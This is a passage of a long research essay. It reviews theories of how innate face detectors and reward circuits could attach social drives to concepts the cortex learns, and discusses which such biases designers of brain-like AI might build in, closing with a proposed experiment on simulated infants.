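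Landau and Keren favour judging what a system's activity represents by what the system uses it for. By that standard, a newborn's blob detector could represent faces even though an electrical socket also sets it off, if it evolved because it turned infants towards faces. A network unit that responded to the same pictures would need a comparable role in what the network does. Researchers can test for one by switching the unit off, as Prince and colleagues did with their face units. Usama and Chang ran a similar test on language models. They could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct, slightly better than by always guessing the more common outcome, but removing that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. A classifier that can read "face" from a network's activity is similarly weak evidence that the network uses the category.

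## How innate drives could attach to learned concepts

A child who can recognise faces also cares about them. She enjoys her father's smile and may cry when a stranger leans over the cot. A neural network with an excellent face category has no such reactions unless its designers connect the category to something that produces them. In the brain, a crude innate face detector might make that connection by marking which learned categories should trigger innate social reactions. It could do this even if the cortex learned to recognise faces without its help.

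Byrnes develops this idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (preprint, version 3, May 2026). He wants to know how people come to care about each other's welfare, partly because someone may one day build an AI that learns the way the brain does.

### Concepts without labels

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few others) the Learning Subsystem. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem, which supplies the rewards and other signals that guide the learning. His earlier post *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives an example from the hypothalamus. When an animal is undernourished, one group of neurons there produces hunger, makes getting food rewarding, slows growth, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

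Social reactions are harder to build this way. Suppose an acquaintance's remark about politics implies that you are stupid. You understand the remark through learned concepts, as a pattern of activity in your cortex. Byrnes compares the knowledge stored in the cortex to a huge table with entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", none of which is labeled "insult" or "face". The insult still hurts, so something must connect the pattern in your cortex to an innate reaction. Byrnes calls explaining this connection the symbol-grounding problem.

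The layout of the cortex provides a partial label, because genes can determine which region receives sounds and which receives sights. That isn't enough for social reactions. You may react very differently to hearing that one person finds you attractive than to hearing the same about someone else, even though both involve the same kinds of data.

### What a genome can specify

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2022 in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He starts with a designer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the designer can't write a program that reads the number of trees from the network's activity, because nobody knows which units will represent trees. Turner argues that genes likewise can't wire a fear circuit to the neurons that represent a concept such as death, because those neurons will probably be different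 in each brain. In his view, genes also can't directly specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about their family, or that another person has higher status.

However, genes can specify a detector that works on raw sensory input. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces, connected to the cells that carry signals out of the eye. Those cells are in a predictable place in everyone.

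Learned concepts might also form in predictable places. If everyone learns edges, then shapes, then people, the concept of a person might always form in the same position relative to the others. Turner rejects this because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas and still care about other people. His argument is weaker for faces than for death, since Arbel and colleagues found that faces presented as sound activated roughly the usual face region in blind adults. Turner also raised his estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events from 3% in August 2022 to 30% in October 2024, after the discovery of a training method that confines what a network learns to chosen parts of it.

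The human genome is too small to list every connection in the cortex. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the genome holds about 10^9 bits. Listing the connections among the cortex's roughly 10^10 neurons would take at least 10^15 bits. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough for such a list. It can hold about 200 million bits, and a full table of which of the worm's 302 neurons connect takes about 90,000.

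*Lost in translation* gives rough human figures of 6 × 10^9 bits for the genome and 10^14 connections for the brain, or about 17,000 times as many connections as bits. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive list of a mouse's connections would fill 10 terabytes, but cautions that such figures overestimate the information needed because they allow for many wiring diagrams that could never occur. On any of these estimates, genes must still specify rules for wiring the cortex rather than list its connections.

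This mismatch is called the genomic bottleneck, and it still allows a lot of innate skill. Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a larger one that classified handwritten digits. Given the identities of two units, the small network produced the strength of the connection between them. It had 322 times fewer adjustable numbers than the large network, yet the large network classified 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with 10% for random connections and about 98% after ordinary training. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy before training was still 79%. A detector for three dark blobs would presumably need far less information than a digit classifier.

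So the bottleneck doesn't establish Turner's conclusion. A genome has room to single out one neuron among 10^10, since that takes only about 33 bits. But no one can tell in advance what that neuron will come to represent. Shuvaev and colleagues' network avoided this problem because its output unit for "7" was in the same place every time. A cortex that learns from scratch has no output unit for "face" until it learns one, and that unit could be anywhere.

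### From a detector to a social reaction

Byrnes's solution is a learning circuit that can take input from anywhere in the cortex but always sends its output to the same place. He illustrates it with imprinting in young geese, which happens 13 to 16 hours after hatching. He suggests that a crude detector in the midbrain fires when something roughly mother-like is in view. The detector can't be very selective, since goslings also become attached to boots and boxes. Each time it fires, the learning circuit strengthens its connections from whatever is active in the gosling's learned visual areas. The learning stops after the 16th hour. The circuit now responds to one particular goose, and its output follows a genetically specified path to the circuits for following and staying close. Byrnes finds this account plausible but says he hasn't read the research on imprinting closely.

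The forum version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, last revised in November 2025, extends the scheme to people.

1. Innate detectors in Anna's brainstem respond to simple signs of a person, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
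2. Anna's eyes and head turn towards Ben, and her attention moves to what she is seeing. Her cortex is now representing Ben instead of continuing a daydream.
3. The flag trains a short-term predictor, a small learning circuit that is probably in the amygdala or a related area. The predictor receives signals from the cortex, and it adjusts its connections until its output matches the flag.
4. Later, the predictor can switch on the flag without the detectors, for instance when Anna thinks about Ben while he is away.
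5. While the flag is on, the part of Anna's cortex that represents bodily feelings briefly stops following her own body. Any feeling it represents at that moment is one that she associates with Ben.
6. Other predictors, which learned from Anna's own feelings, convert this into a signal for the Steering Subsystem, such as "pleasure" or "displeasure".
7. An innate circuit combines that signal with another that marks Ben as a friend or an enemy. If he is a friend, his pleasure is rewarding to Anna. If he is an enemy, his displeasure is.

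Without the shift of attention in the second step, the predictor for fear might learn to respond to the wrong thing, such as a singer Anna was daydreaming about when a spider appeared.

The predictors in the sixth step also need to stop learning at the right moments. When Anna sees someone punch Ben in the stomach, her pain predictor responds slightly, because her concept of Ben being punched overlaps with her concept of being punched herself. Since Anna isn't hurt, ordinary learning would gradually remove this response as an error, and she would lose any reaction to other people's pain. Byrnes proposes that these predictors learn only while Anna is attending to her own body.

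Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. When Ben looks Anna in the eye, he is thinking about her and her detectors fire strongly. The feelings she reads from him at such moments are mostly about her, so the circuit rewards her for pleasing him. The reward also depends on how aroused she is, which is why her boss's approval can matter more to her than a neighbour's. Byrnes predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but says he hasn't checked.

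Byrnes is most confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the attention and the reading of feelings, and calls the particular social circuits speculative. As related evidence from animals, he cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only rats they were friendly with. He points out that this doesn't require anything like the fifth step, since a rat might find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding. Nobody has found the flag. He suggests locating the face detector first, tracing where its outputs go, and studying those places one at a time.

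The detector's location is uncertain. Byrnes favours the superior colliculus but thinks it could be in a neighbouring structure. The detector's inputs matter more than its location, because a detector that depended on what the cortex had learned couldn't supervise a newborn's learning. If the newborn's face signal comes through the visual cortex, as it seems to in adult macaques, that part of the cortex must work well enough at birth to carry the signal.

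### What a noisy detector can pick out

A detector this crude will make many mistakes, as Byrnes expects. Suppose faces make up 20% of an infant's views, and the detector fires on 80% of faces and 10% of other views. In 1,000 views, it fires on 160 of the 200 faces and 80 of the 800 other views, so two thirds of its 240 signals are correct.

Now suppose that the cortex has already sorted its views into groups, without labels, and that the predictor only has to learn how often the detector fires for each group. If a share f of the views in a group are faces, the detector fires on a share

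0.8f + 0.1(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.7f

of them. This assumes that it is equally likely to fire on anything that isn't a face.

| Group that the cortex has formed | Views that are faces | Views that set off the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 100% | 80% |
| Heads, a third of them seen from behind | 67% | 57% |
| Views of the kitchen | 30% | 31% |
| Views of the bedroom | 20% | 24% |
| Views of the garden | 10% | 17% |
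| Toys | 0% | 10% |

If there is a group for faces, ten views of each group are almost always enough to distinguish it from a group such as toys. The detector has only a 0.6% chance of firing on fewer than five of the ten faces, and a 0.2% chance of firing on five or more of the ten toys. The predictor can then become more accurate than the signal that trained it, because it responds to the whole group, including the 40 faces in every 1,000 views that the detector missed, and ignores the 80 false alarms.

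If the cortex has sorted its views only by room, the face detector is a poor guide to which group social reactions should attach to. Kitchen views set it off most often, but 70% of them contain no face. An infant whose social reactions attached to that group would react socially to the kitchen even with no face in view. More data would not correct this, because the kitchen would still be the best match.

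The predictor could build its own category from simpler features, such as edges and blobs. But as with Harari's hand detections, more examples correct only random mistakes, and a fixed circuit makes the same mistake every time it gets the same picture. If the circuit misses faces in profile and fires at electrical sockets, a flexible predictor will learn to do the same and be wrong about the same 120 views in every 1,000.

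A commenter who discussed the scheme with Byrnes online illustrated this problem with cats, asking whether a learner could end up with a good cat detector if a fifth of its training pictures showed cats and a crude detector supplied the labels. The commenter suspected that it could, if it also used the cortex's own model of what the world usually looks like. The learner would count something as a cat only if it resembled the pictures that set off the crude detector and also fitted the cortex's model of cats. It could then reject a stuffed toy that set off the detector, even if it had never seen one before. Byrnes had guessed, with low confidence, that the predictor in the amygdala is only about two layers deep. A circuit that shallow probably couldn't build a good concept of a face from edges and blobs, so it would have to use one that the cortex had already formed.

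The scheme therefore depends on "face" being close to a natural abstraction. If the innate bias mainly helps the brain learn to see faces, the infant needs it less when the category is more natural. If the bias instead marks which concept matters, a crude detector can work because the category is natural, but the infant still needs the detector. Without it, the infant might form exactly the same concept of a face and have no innate reason to care about it. Comparing how well two learners recognise faces would not reveal this difference.

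Other signals could still make faces matter to an infant without innate attention to them. Parents bring food and warmth, so their faces would become attractive through ordinary reward. The gloved hands of caretakers may have become attractive to Arcaro's face-deprived monkeys in the same way. Those monkeys later settled normally into social groups, which is a reason to doubt that attachment to other animals depends on seeing faces early. Voices, smells and touch may have been enough to attach the monkeys' innate social drives to other animals.

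### If the cortex already has some structure

Byrnes's problem is most severe if the cortex starts without any useful organisation. *Complex computation from developmental priors* argues that evolved wiring rules can build complex behaviours into a developing brain, and gives fetal responses to face-like objects as an example, although the fetal experiments are weak evidence for this. Zador compares face processing to the brain's map of space. In rats, this map is made up of neurons in the hippocampus that each respond when the rat is in a particular place, and it appears when young rats first explore outside the nest. Rats have an innate tendency to form the map but learn the places on it. If there is a similar innate tendency for faces, genes could perhaps specify a direct connection from the future face region to the hypothalamus, without needing a detector to find the right concept.

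The face-deprived monkeys suggest a problem with that design. The regions that normally come to respond to faces came to prefer hands and objects in these monkeys, so a fixed connection would have attached their social reactions to hands and objects. In most infants, though, these regions do come to respond to faces, so the design could have evolved even if it fails in infants raised without seeing them.

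A fixed connection would be much less useful for other social reactions. A region that responds to faces can signal that someone is there, but probably no region develops in the same place in everyone and responds only to being insulted. The two designs could also work together. Byrnes assumes that genes direct the gosling's predictor towards visual inputs, and a rough layout within the visual cortex would narrow its search further.

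A reviewer of Turner's post objected that evolution had already solved the problem of attaching innate drives to learned concepts. On the reviewer's account, older circuits control the body and the cortex learns partly by predicting the body's state, so its concepts are tied to those circuits from the beginning. The reviewer argued that just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is enough to set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his post should have discussed this, but asked what evidence there was that genes can access abstract concepts in this way.

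Byrnes's scheme includes something similar, since his predictors also learn from bodily reactions, but something has to produce the reaction the first time. A child who had never been hurt or warned would need an innate trigger, such as a loud noise or a threatening expression, before her cortex could learn to predict fear. Byrnes also argues that prediction alone leaves the concepts unlabelled, so even if some pattern in the cortex reliably comes before fear, the hypothalamus can't use it until a predictor has connected it to a fixed output.

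### When the concepts change

The cortex keeps learning after a predictor has attached to one of its concepts. A commenter on *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* points out that if the patterns representing "mother" change, a predictor that stopped learning at 16 hours will gradually become worse at detecting her. People also change, and a parent's attachment has to last as a baby becomes a teenager.

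Byrnes replies that this may not be a serious problem, because brains seem to overwrite old learning less than artificial networks do. He is doubtful about the obvious remedy of letting the predictor train itself. The predictor could, for instance, adjust itself to be fully confident whenever it was more than 95% confident that it was seeing the mother. That might keep it responding to her, or it might slowly start responding to meaningless patterns, since no independent signal would correct it. He suggests that an older goose might switch to another mechanism, such as a desire to be near geese it knows very well.

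For faces, a detector that keeps working could supply the independent signal. The adult colliculus still responds to faces, so it could correct the predictor throughout life. This correction would matter most in infancy. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, a newborn's cortex has no category for faces, and whatever the predictor learns in the first days will soon be out of date. The predictor therefore has to keep learning at least until the cortex has formed that category. In the Dublin scans, high-level visual cortex already distinguished some categories at two months, about when the newborn preference for faces is weakest. If the preference weakens because the detector's signal is fading, the signal would fade just as the cortex became able to use it. But infants could also stop turning towards faces while the detector continued to train the predictor.

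### Dolls, puppies and photographs

A detector for three blobs fires at a doll or a photograph as readily as at a person. A good concept of a face isn't enough for the cortex to correct this, because a doll has a face too. The cortex would also need concepts that separate the two, such as "person" and "doll", and the detectors would have to favour "person".

Detectors for other senses might help distinguish people from dolls, depending on how they combine. Suppose the face detector fires in 80% of encounters with people and 80% of those with dolls, while a voice detector fires in half of the encounters with people and none with dolls. If either detector can switch on the flag and they fire independently, the flag comes on in 90% of encounters with people and 80% of those with dolls, which hardly separates them. If both detectors must fire, the flag comes on in 40% of encounters with people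 and none with dolls. Byrnes describes each of his detectors as triggering the flag, so his version is closer to the first and would make children respond socially to dolls.

Adults are moved by cartoon characters, and a commenter on Byrnes's post thinks that puppies and baby rabbits easily fool people's sense of "my child" if they spend enough time with them. These reactions are consistent with an innate attraction to faces that helps mark concepts, but they would also fit one that had no such role, so they are weak evidence.

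The later steps could limit the effects of this error. The compassion circuit responds to the feelings that the child's cortex associates with whatever has her attention, so the flag may come on without producing any compassion if she associates no feelings with the doll. But if she imagines that the doll is sad, the circuit will respond as it would to anyone else's sadness.

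## Which biases to build into a brain-like learning system

Byrnes expects AI researchers to eventually build systems organised like the brain, with a large network that learns from scratch and a smaller set of fixed circuits that supply its rewards. Anyone who built one would have to decide how many of a newborn's innate biases to copy. A bias towards faces might save the system a lot of learning, or it might be a hand-designed feature that hinders the system once it has enough data.

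### The bitter lesson and the sweet lesson

The best-known argument against building in a newborn's biases comes from Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what people knew about the problem. This helped for a while, but simpler methods that used search or learning with far more computation later did better. Sutton concludes that designers should build in ways of discovering structure and leave out their own theories of space, objects or other agents, which would include a detector for the three dark blobs of a face.

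The argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, which helps some learners more than others. A Go program can use more computation to play millions of games against itself, but a robot in a family's home sees its owners' faces at the same rate however fast its processors are. More computation would only let the robot learn more from each hour at home.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, makes the opposite case. It divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and claims that researchers have largely mastered the first two but not the third. An animal can't learn from a reward for leaving descendants, because the reward would come too late. Evolution therefore supplied rewards for intermediate things such as warmth, play and exploration, and these rewards differ between species. A beaver might get one for picking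 up sticks, while a human infant's circuits direct it to faces and voices. The essay draws on Byrnes, who thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of such signals.

Some of the essay's evidence is stronger than the rest. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. But those regions also control functions such as breathing and body temperature, so they might need many cell types even if few of them help train the cortex. Songbirds are a more convincing example. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the song of an older bird, so the reward depends on something the young bird has learned. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the brain's centre for learning associations. Brains evidently use specialised training signals, but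 this doesn't show which ones are worth copying in an engineered system.

The two essays conflict less than their titles suggest. Both favour a general learner, and Sutton doesn't discuss where rewards should come from. Even a Go program that learns only from its own games needs a rule for who has won. The essays disagree about how specific the reward signals should be and who should write them. A reward for anything face-like contains a designer's guess about what faces look like. By Sutton's argument, that guess should help early and hinder later.

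An automated search for good training signals might satisfy both sides, since Sutton wants methods, not researchers, to find the approximations. The search would take a lot of computing, because the obvious way to score a candidate reward is to train a new learner with it. If each training run took an hour, trying 10,000 rewards on one machine would take more than a year.

Sutton's examples are also all about how well a system does a task, whereas the sweet lesson is largely about what a system comes to want. More data of the same kind wouldn't give a system something to want. The *Asterisk* essay acknowledges that Byrnes's account has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. It also expects that testing the account would take large brain-mapping projects and several years.

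### Five ways to build in a bias

| Design choice | What the designer builds | Main cost | How failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Richer architecture or objective | Connections or a training goal that assume something about the world | The assumption remains even where it is false | An early lead that reverses as the data increase |
| Training on generated patterns | Starting weights that suit the expected tasks | The designer has to guess which patterns to generate | Good results on the generated patterns but not on real ones |
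| Gaze policy | A fixed circuit that turns the camera towards face-like things | Fewer views of everything else | Long looks at electrical sockets and poor recognition of rooms |
| Ordered curriculum | A timetable, such as faces first and hands later | Early choices may be hard to undo | Worse face recognition after the switch, or hands that the system never learns well |
| Reward for attending to people | A signal that the learner will work to get | The learner may find cheaper ways to get it | A preference for a poster over a person |

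In 2020, Zaadnoordijk and colleagues drew a similar list of five lessons from research on infants' first year of life: the newborn's brain structure and biases guide learning from the start; infants learn from several senses together; their growing abilities change what they experience; they choose what to attend to; and other people help them learn. They argue against the view that "the data will fix it", but their paper is a review and doesn't compare the benefit of applying each lesson with the benefit of adding more data.

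Architectural biases have the longest record of success. Sutton himself notes that modern vision systems use convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. In Pandey and colleagues' virtual room, convolutional networks also coped with a fixed gaze that left transformers only partly sensitive to shape. A training objective can do more damage than an architecture because it can train the network to discard information it needs, such as gaze direction.

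The best evidence for building in a gaze policy is that networks learned toys better from the parts of a scene toddlers looked at than from the whole camera view. But none of those experiments switched an innate face bias on or off, and a gaze policy can be defined without reference to faces. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe experiments in which infants looked longest at things of intermediate complexity. They also cite simulations in which networks learned most when they could choose whatever was newest relative to what they had already learned. A learner that chooses its input this way might look at faces a lot while learning them and then move on, whereas a fixed face detector would keep turning the camera back to them.

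A curriculum can work even without faces. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite networks that performed better after starting on blurred images, much as infants start with blurred vision. But they also describe two problems with ordering the data. A temporary defect in a network's early input can impair it permanently. And a network that learns all the examples of one category before starting on another often loses the first, which is known as catastrophic interference. A system that learned faces in its first month and hands in its second might therefore forget the faces. Designers can reduce this by replaying old examples, although Zaadnoordijk and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved.

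Rewards for attending to people have the least direct evidence. Unlike with a gaze policy, the learner will act to get these rewards, and might cross a room to find someone. Infants benefit from being near people. Parents follow an infant's attention, redirect it and exaggerate their own actions. In one experiment, infants who had watched an adult operate a knob were more successful at repeating the action than infants who had only handled the knob themselves. The reward might help an artificial learner benefit in the same way, but only if the people around it behaved like parents and it could learn from what they did.

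A system can also learn from people in ways that don't involve faces. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2026) built agents that combine other people's spoken or written advice with direct experience. A learner with a microphone could use Anna's voice to connect views of her from different days. Infants learn to pair voices with faces, and the pairing itself requires no face detector.

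### Transferring a chosen bias through training

A designer may know what bias a network should have but not which weights would produce it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to solve this problem for one bias in language learning, a preference for simple grammatical rules. A Bayesian model can express this preference exactly as a prior, which gives the probability of each possible rule before the learner has seen any data. McCoy and Griffiths transferred the prior to a neural network by meta-learning. A program generated artificial languages by combining basic operations such as "repeat one or more times", and languages that needed fewer operations came up more often. The researchers then adjusted the network's starting weights over many thousands of these languages, each time checking how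 well a copy of the network did on new strings after training on some examples.

They then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that were new to it. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian model designed for the task, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many as the Bayesian model. The network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

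The network could also learn from 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children, far too much data for the Bayesian model. The results below are perplexities, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between at each point, so lower is better.

| Network and amount of English | Ordinary start | Transferred bias | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
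| Large network, all the text | 19.75 | 19.67 | 0.4% |
| Large network, half the text | 23.4 | 22.7 | 3% |
| Small network, 1/32 of the text | 57.4 | 51.2 | 11% |

The bias helped more when the network had less data, except that large networks with very little text hardly benefited. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that a network needs a certain amount of English to adapt a bias it acquired from languages with at most ten symbols, and that larger networks need more. The bias helped mainly with the kinds of sentences they had designed it for. On one set of grammar tests, the advantage came almost entirely from sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room". Without those sentences, the bias made almost no difference to the scores (73.3% and 73.2%).

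Critics doubt that the network acquired any preference for simplicity. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) point out that the original tests stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When they continued training, the network got worse on new strings. The original score also covered only the 25 most common strings in each language.

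The clearest test used a language in which some number of As is followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 As, the network correctly ended strings with up to 38 As and got every longer one wrong. It had clearly generalized beyond its examples, but it hadn't learned to count reliably, because a learner that had found the simple rule would be right for any number.

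In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that preparing a network on a single language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000, as long as that language required something useful such as counting. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't count in the same way. They conclude that the training gives the network reusable parts, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple rules.

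Good starting weights are an inductive bias by the definition used here, whether or not they amount to a prior. The dispute still matters to a designer, who can't assume that a network has learned the bias its training was meant to teach. *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths, 2024) has already applied the method to learning concepts from a few examples. A similar procedure for vision might use generated scenes in which face-like patterns matter. The network might learn to detect faces, top-heavy patterns or symmetry, and testing it on ordinary photographs of faces wouldn't show which.

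Starting weights have two further weaknesses. Later learning can overwrite them, as Well and colleagues' longer training seems to have done, but it doesn't change a fixed circuit that moves the camera. Starting weights also work best on tasks like those used to produce them. Bencomo and colleagues prepared networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. The numbers wrapped round at odd values during preparation and at even values in a later test. With pictures of numbers as input and 20 examples, one type of network had an average squared error of 0.12 on the odd values and 0.87 on the even ones.

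### When a face bias should help

A bias towards faces should help most when the learner has little data and controls its own camera, because it can then turn from the ceiling to a face. A network with a fixed set of photographs can only crop them or train on some of them more often. However, McCoy and Griffiths's results suggest that if the bias comes from artificial patterns that look very different from real faces, a large network may need a fair amount of real data before it benefits.

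The benefit should also be large for things that are rare but important. Suppose a threatening expression appears in one glimpse in 1,000, and a detector raises this to one in 50. The learner then gets 20 times as many examples and loses only about 2% of its other views. The gain for faces in general is smaller because they are already common.

A reward might be necessary if a category depends on the learner's needs. A household robot can't learn from photographs alone which of the people in them it should obey or protect. A gaze policy wouldn't be enough either, since the robot could look at Anna more often and learn what she looks like without learning whether to obey or protect her.

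A face bias would probably add little to a system that learns from millions of photographs taken by people, because those photographs already show faces often and clearly. The same is true if someone supplies plenty of labelled faces, or if curiosity or a familiar voice already draws the learner to people. A designer who cares only about how well the system eventually recognizes faces, and not how long it takes to learn, has little reason to include one.

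### An experiment that varies the bias and the data

To find out whether the bias changes only the speed of learning, experimenters could raise simulated infants in a virtual home. Each would have a movable head and eyes, with sharp vision at the centre and blurred vision at the edges. All of them would have the same kind of network, with random starting weights and the same self-supervised objective. They would differ in what controls their gaze:

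- an undirected gaze that moves around the home without regard to content;
- a pull towards three dark blobs arranged as a face;
- an equally strong pull towards the same pattern upside down;
- curiosity, which directs the gaze to wherever the network's predictions are improving fastest;
- no built-in pull, but a reward whenever a crude face detector responds.

The upside-down pattern is included because any steady gaze might help, whatever it settles on. The people in the home should follow the same script for every learner, so that an adult doesn't come closer to one because it looked back. A second version could let them respond, as real parents do. The home would also need dolls, posters, plates and electrical sockets.

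The experimenters would give each group five data budgets, from 10,000 glimpses to 100 million, each ten times the last. At ten glimpses a second for ten waking hours a day, the largest budget is about nine months of experience. If scores within a group have a standard deviation of about one percentage point, 20 learners per group at each budget would be enough to detect a true difference of one point about 87% of the time. That makes 500 learners in total. Each budget should have its own learners, because a network halfway through a long training schedule isn't equivalent to one at the end of a short schedule.

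The experimenters can measure learning speed by counting the glimpses a learner needs before a simple classifier can use its representations to recognise faces with, say, 90% accuracy. They should do the same for hands, furniture and rooms, to see how much the bias slows learning about other things. To compare final concepts, they could use the pictures and measures from the fair test for "face" described earlier. Learners in the same group will differ somewhat because of their random starting weights, so a difference between groups counts only if it is larger than the differences within them.

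| View | Smaller budgets | Largest budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bias only speeds up learning | The face-seeking learner is ahead on faces | Its concept matches the undirected learner's |
| The bias shapes the concept | The face-seeking learner is ahead on faces | The concepts differ, and more data doesn't close the gap |
| Bitter lesson | The face-seeking learner may be ahead | Learners without a face detector catch up or overtake it |
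| Sweet lesson | The rewarded learner begins to seek out people | It still seeks them when its detector can't respond |
| Curiosity is enough | The curious learner keeps up with the face-seeking one | The two have similar concepts |

The experimenters could learn more by plotting errors on faces against the number of faces seen instead of the number of glimpses. If the bias helps only by supplying more faces, the face-seeking and undirected learners should fall on roughly the same curve. If the face-seeking learner still does better, its views must also have been cleaner or come in a better order. This comparison favors the undirected learner, which will have seen much more of everything else by the time it has seen as many faces.

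The sweet lesson needs a separate test, since a learner rewarded for looking at faces will unsurprisingly look at them. The experimenters could have a person speak from behind a door, with a poster of a face on the opposite wall. The crude detector would respond to the poster but not to the voice. A learner that had attached the reward to its own concept of a person should go to the door, while one that was only seeking face-like blobs should go to the poster.

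The virtual home could itself lead to the wrong conclusion. Designers tend to put more work into a character's face than into the wallpaper, and a face much more detailed than anything else in the room would attract even a learner driven only by curiosity. The experimenters would have to give the other objects as much detail and movement as the faces, or the human interest in faces would get into the data again.
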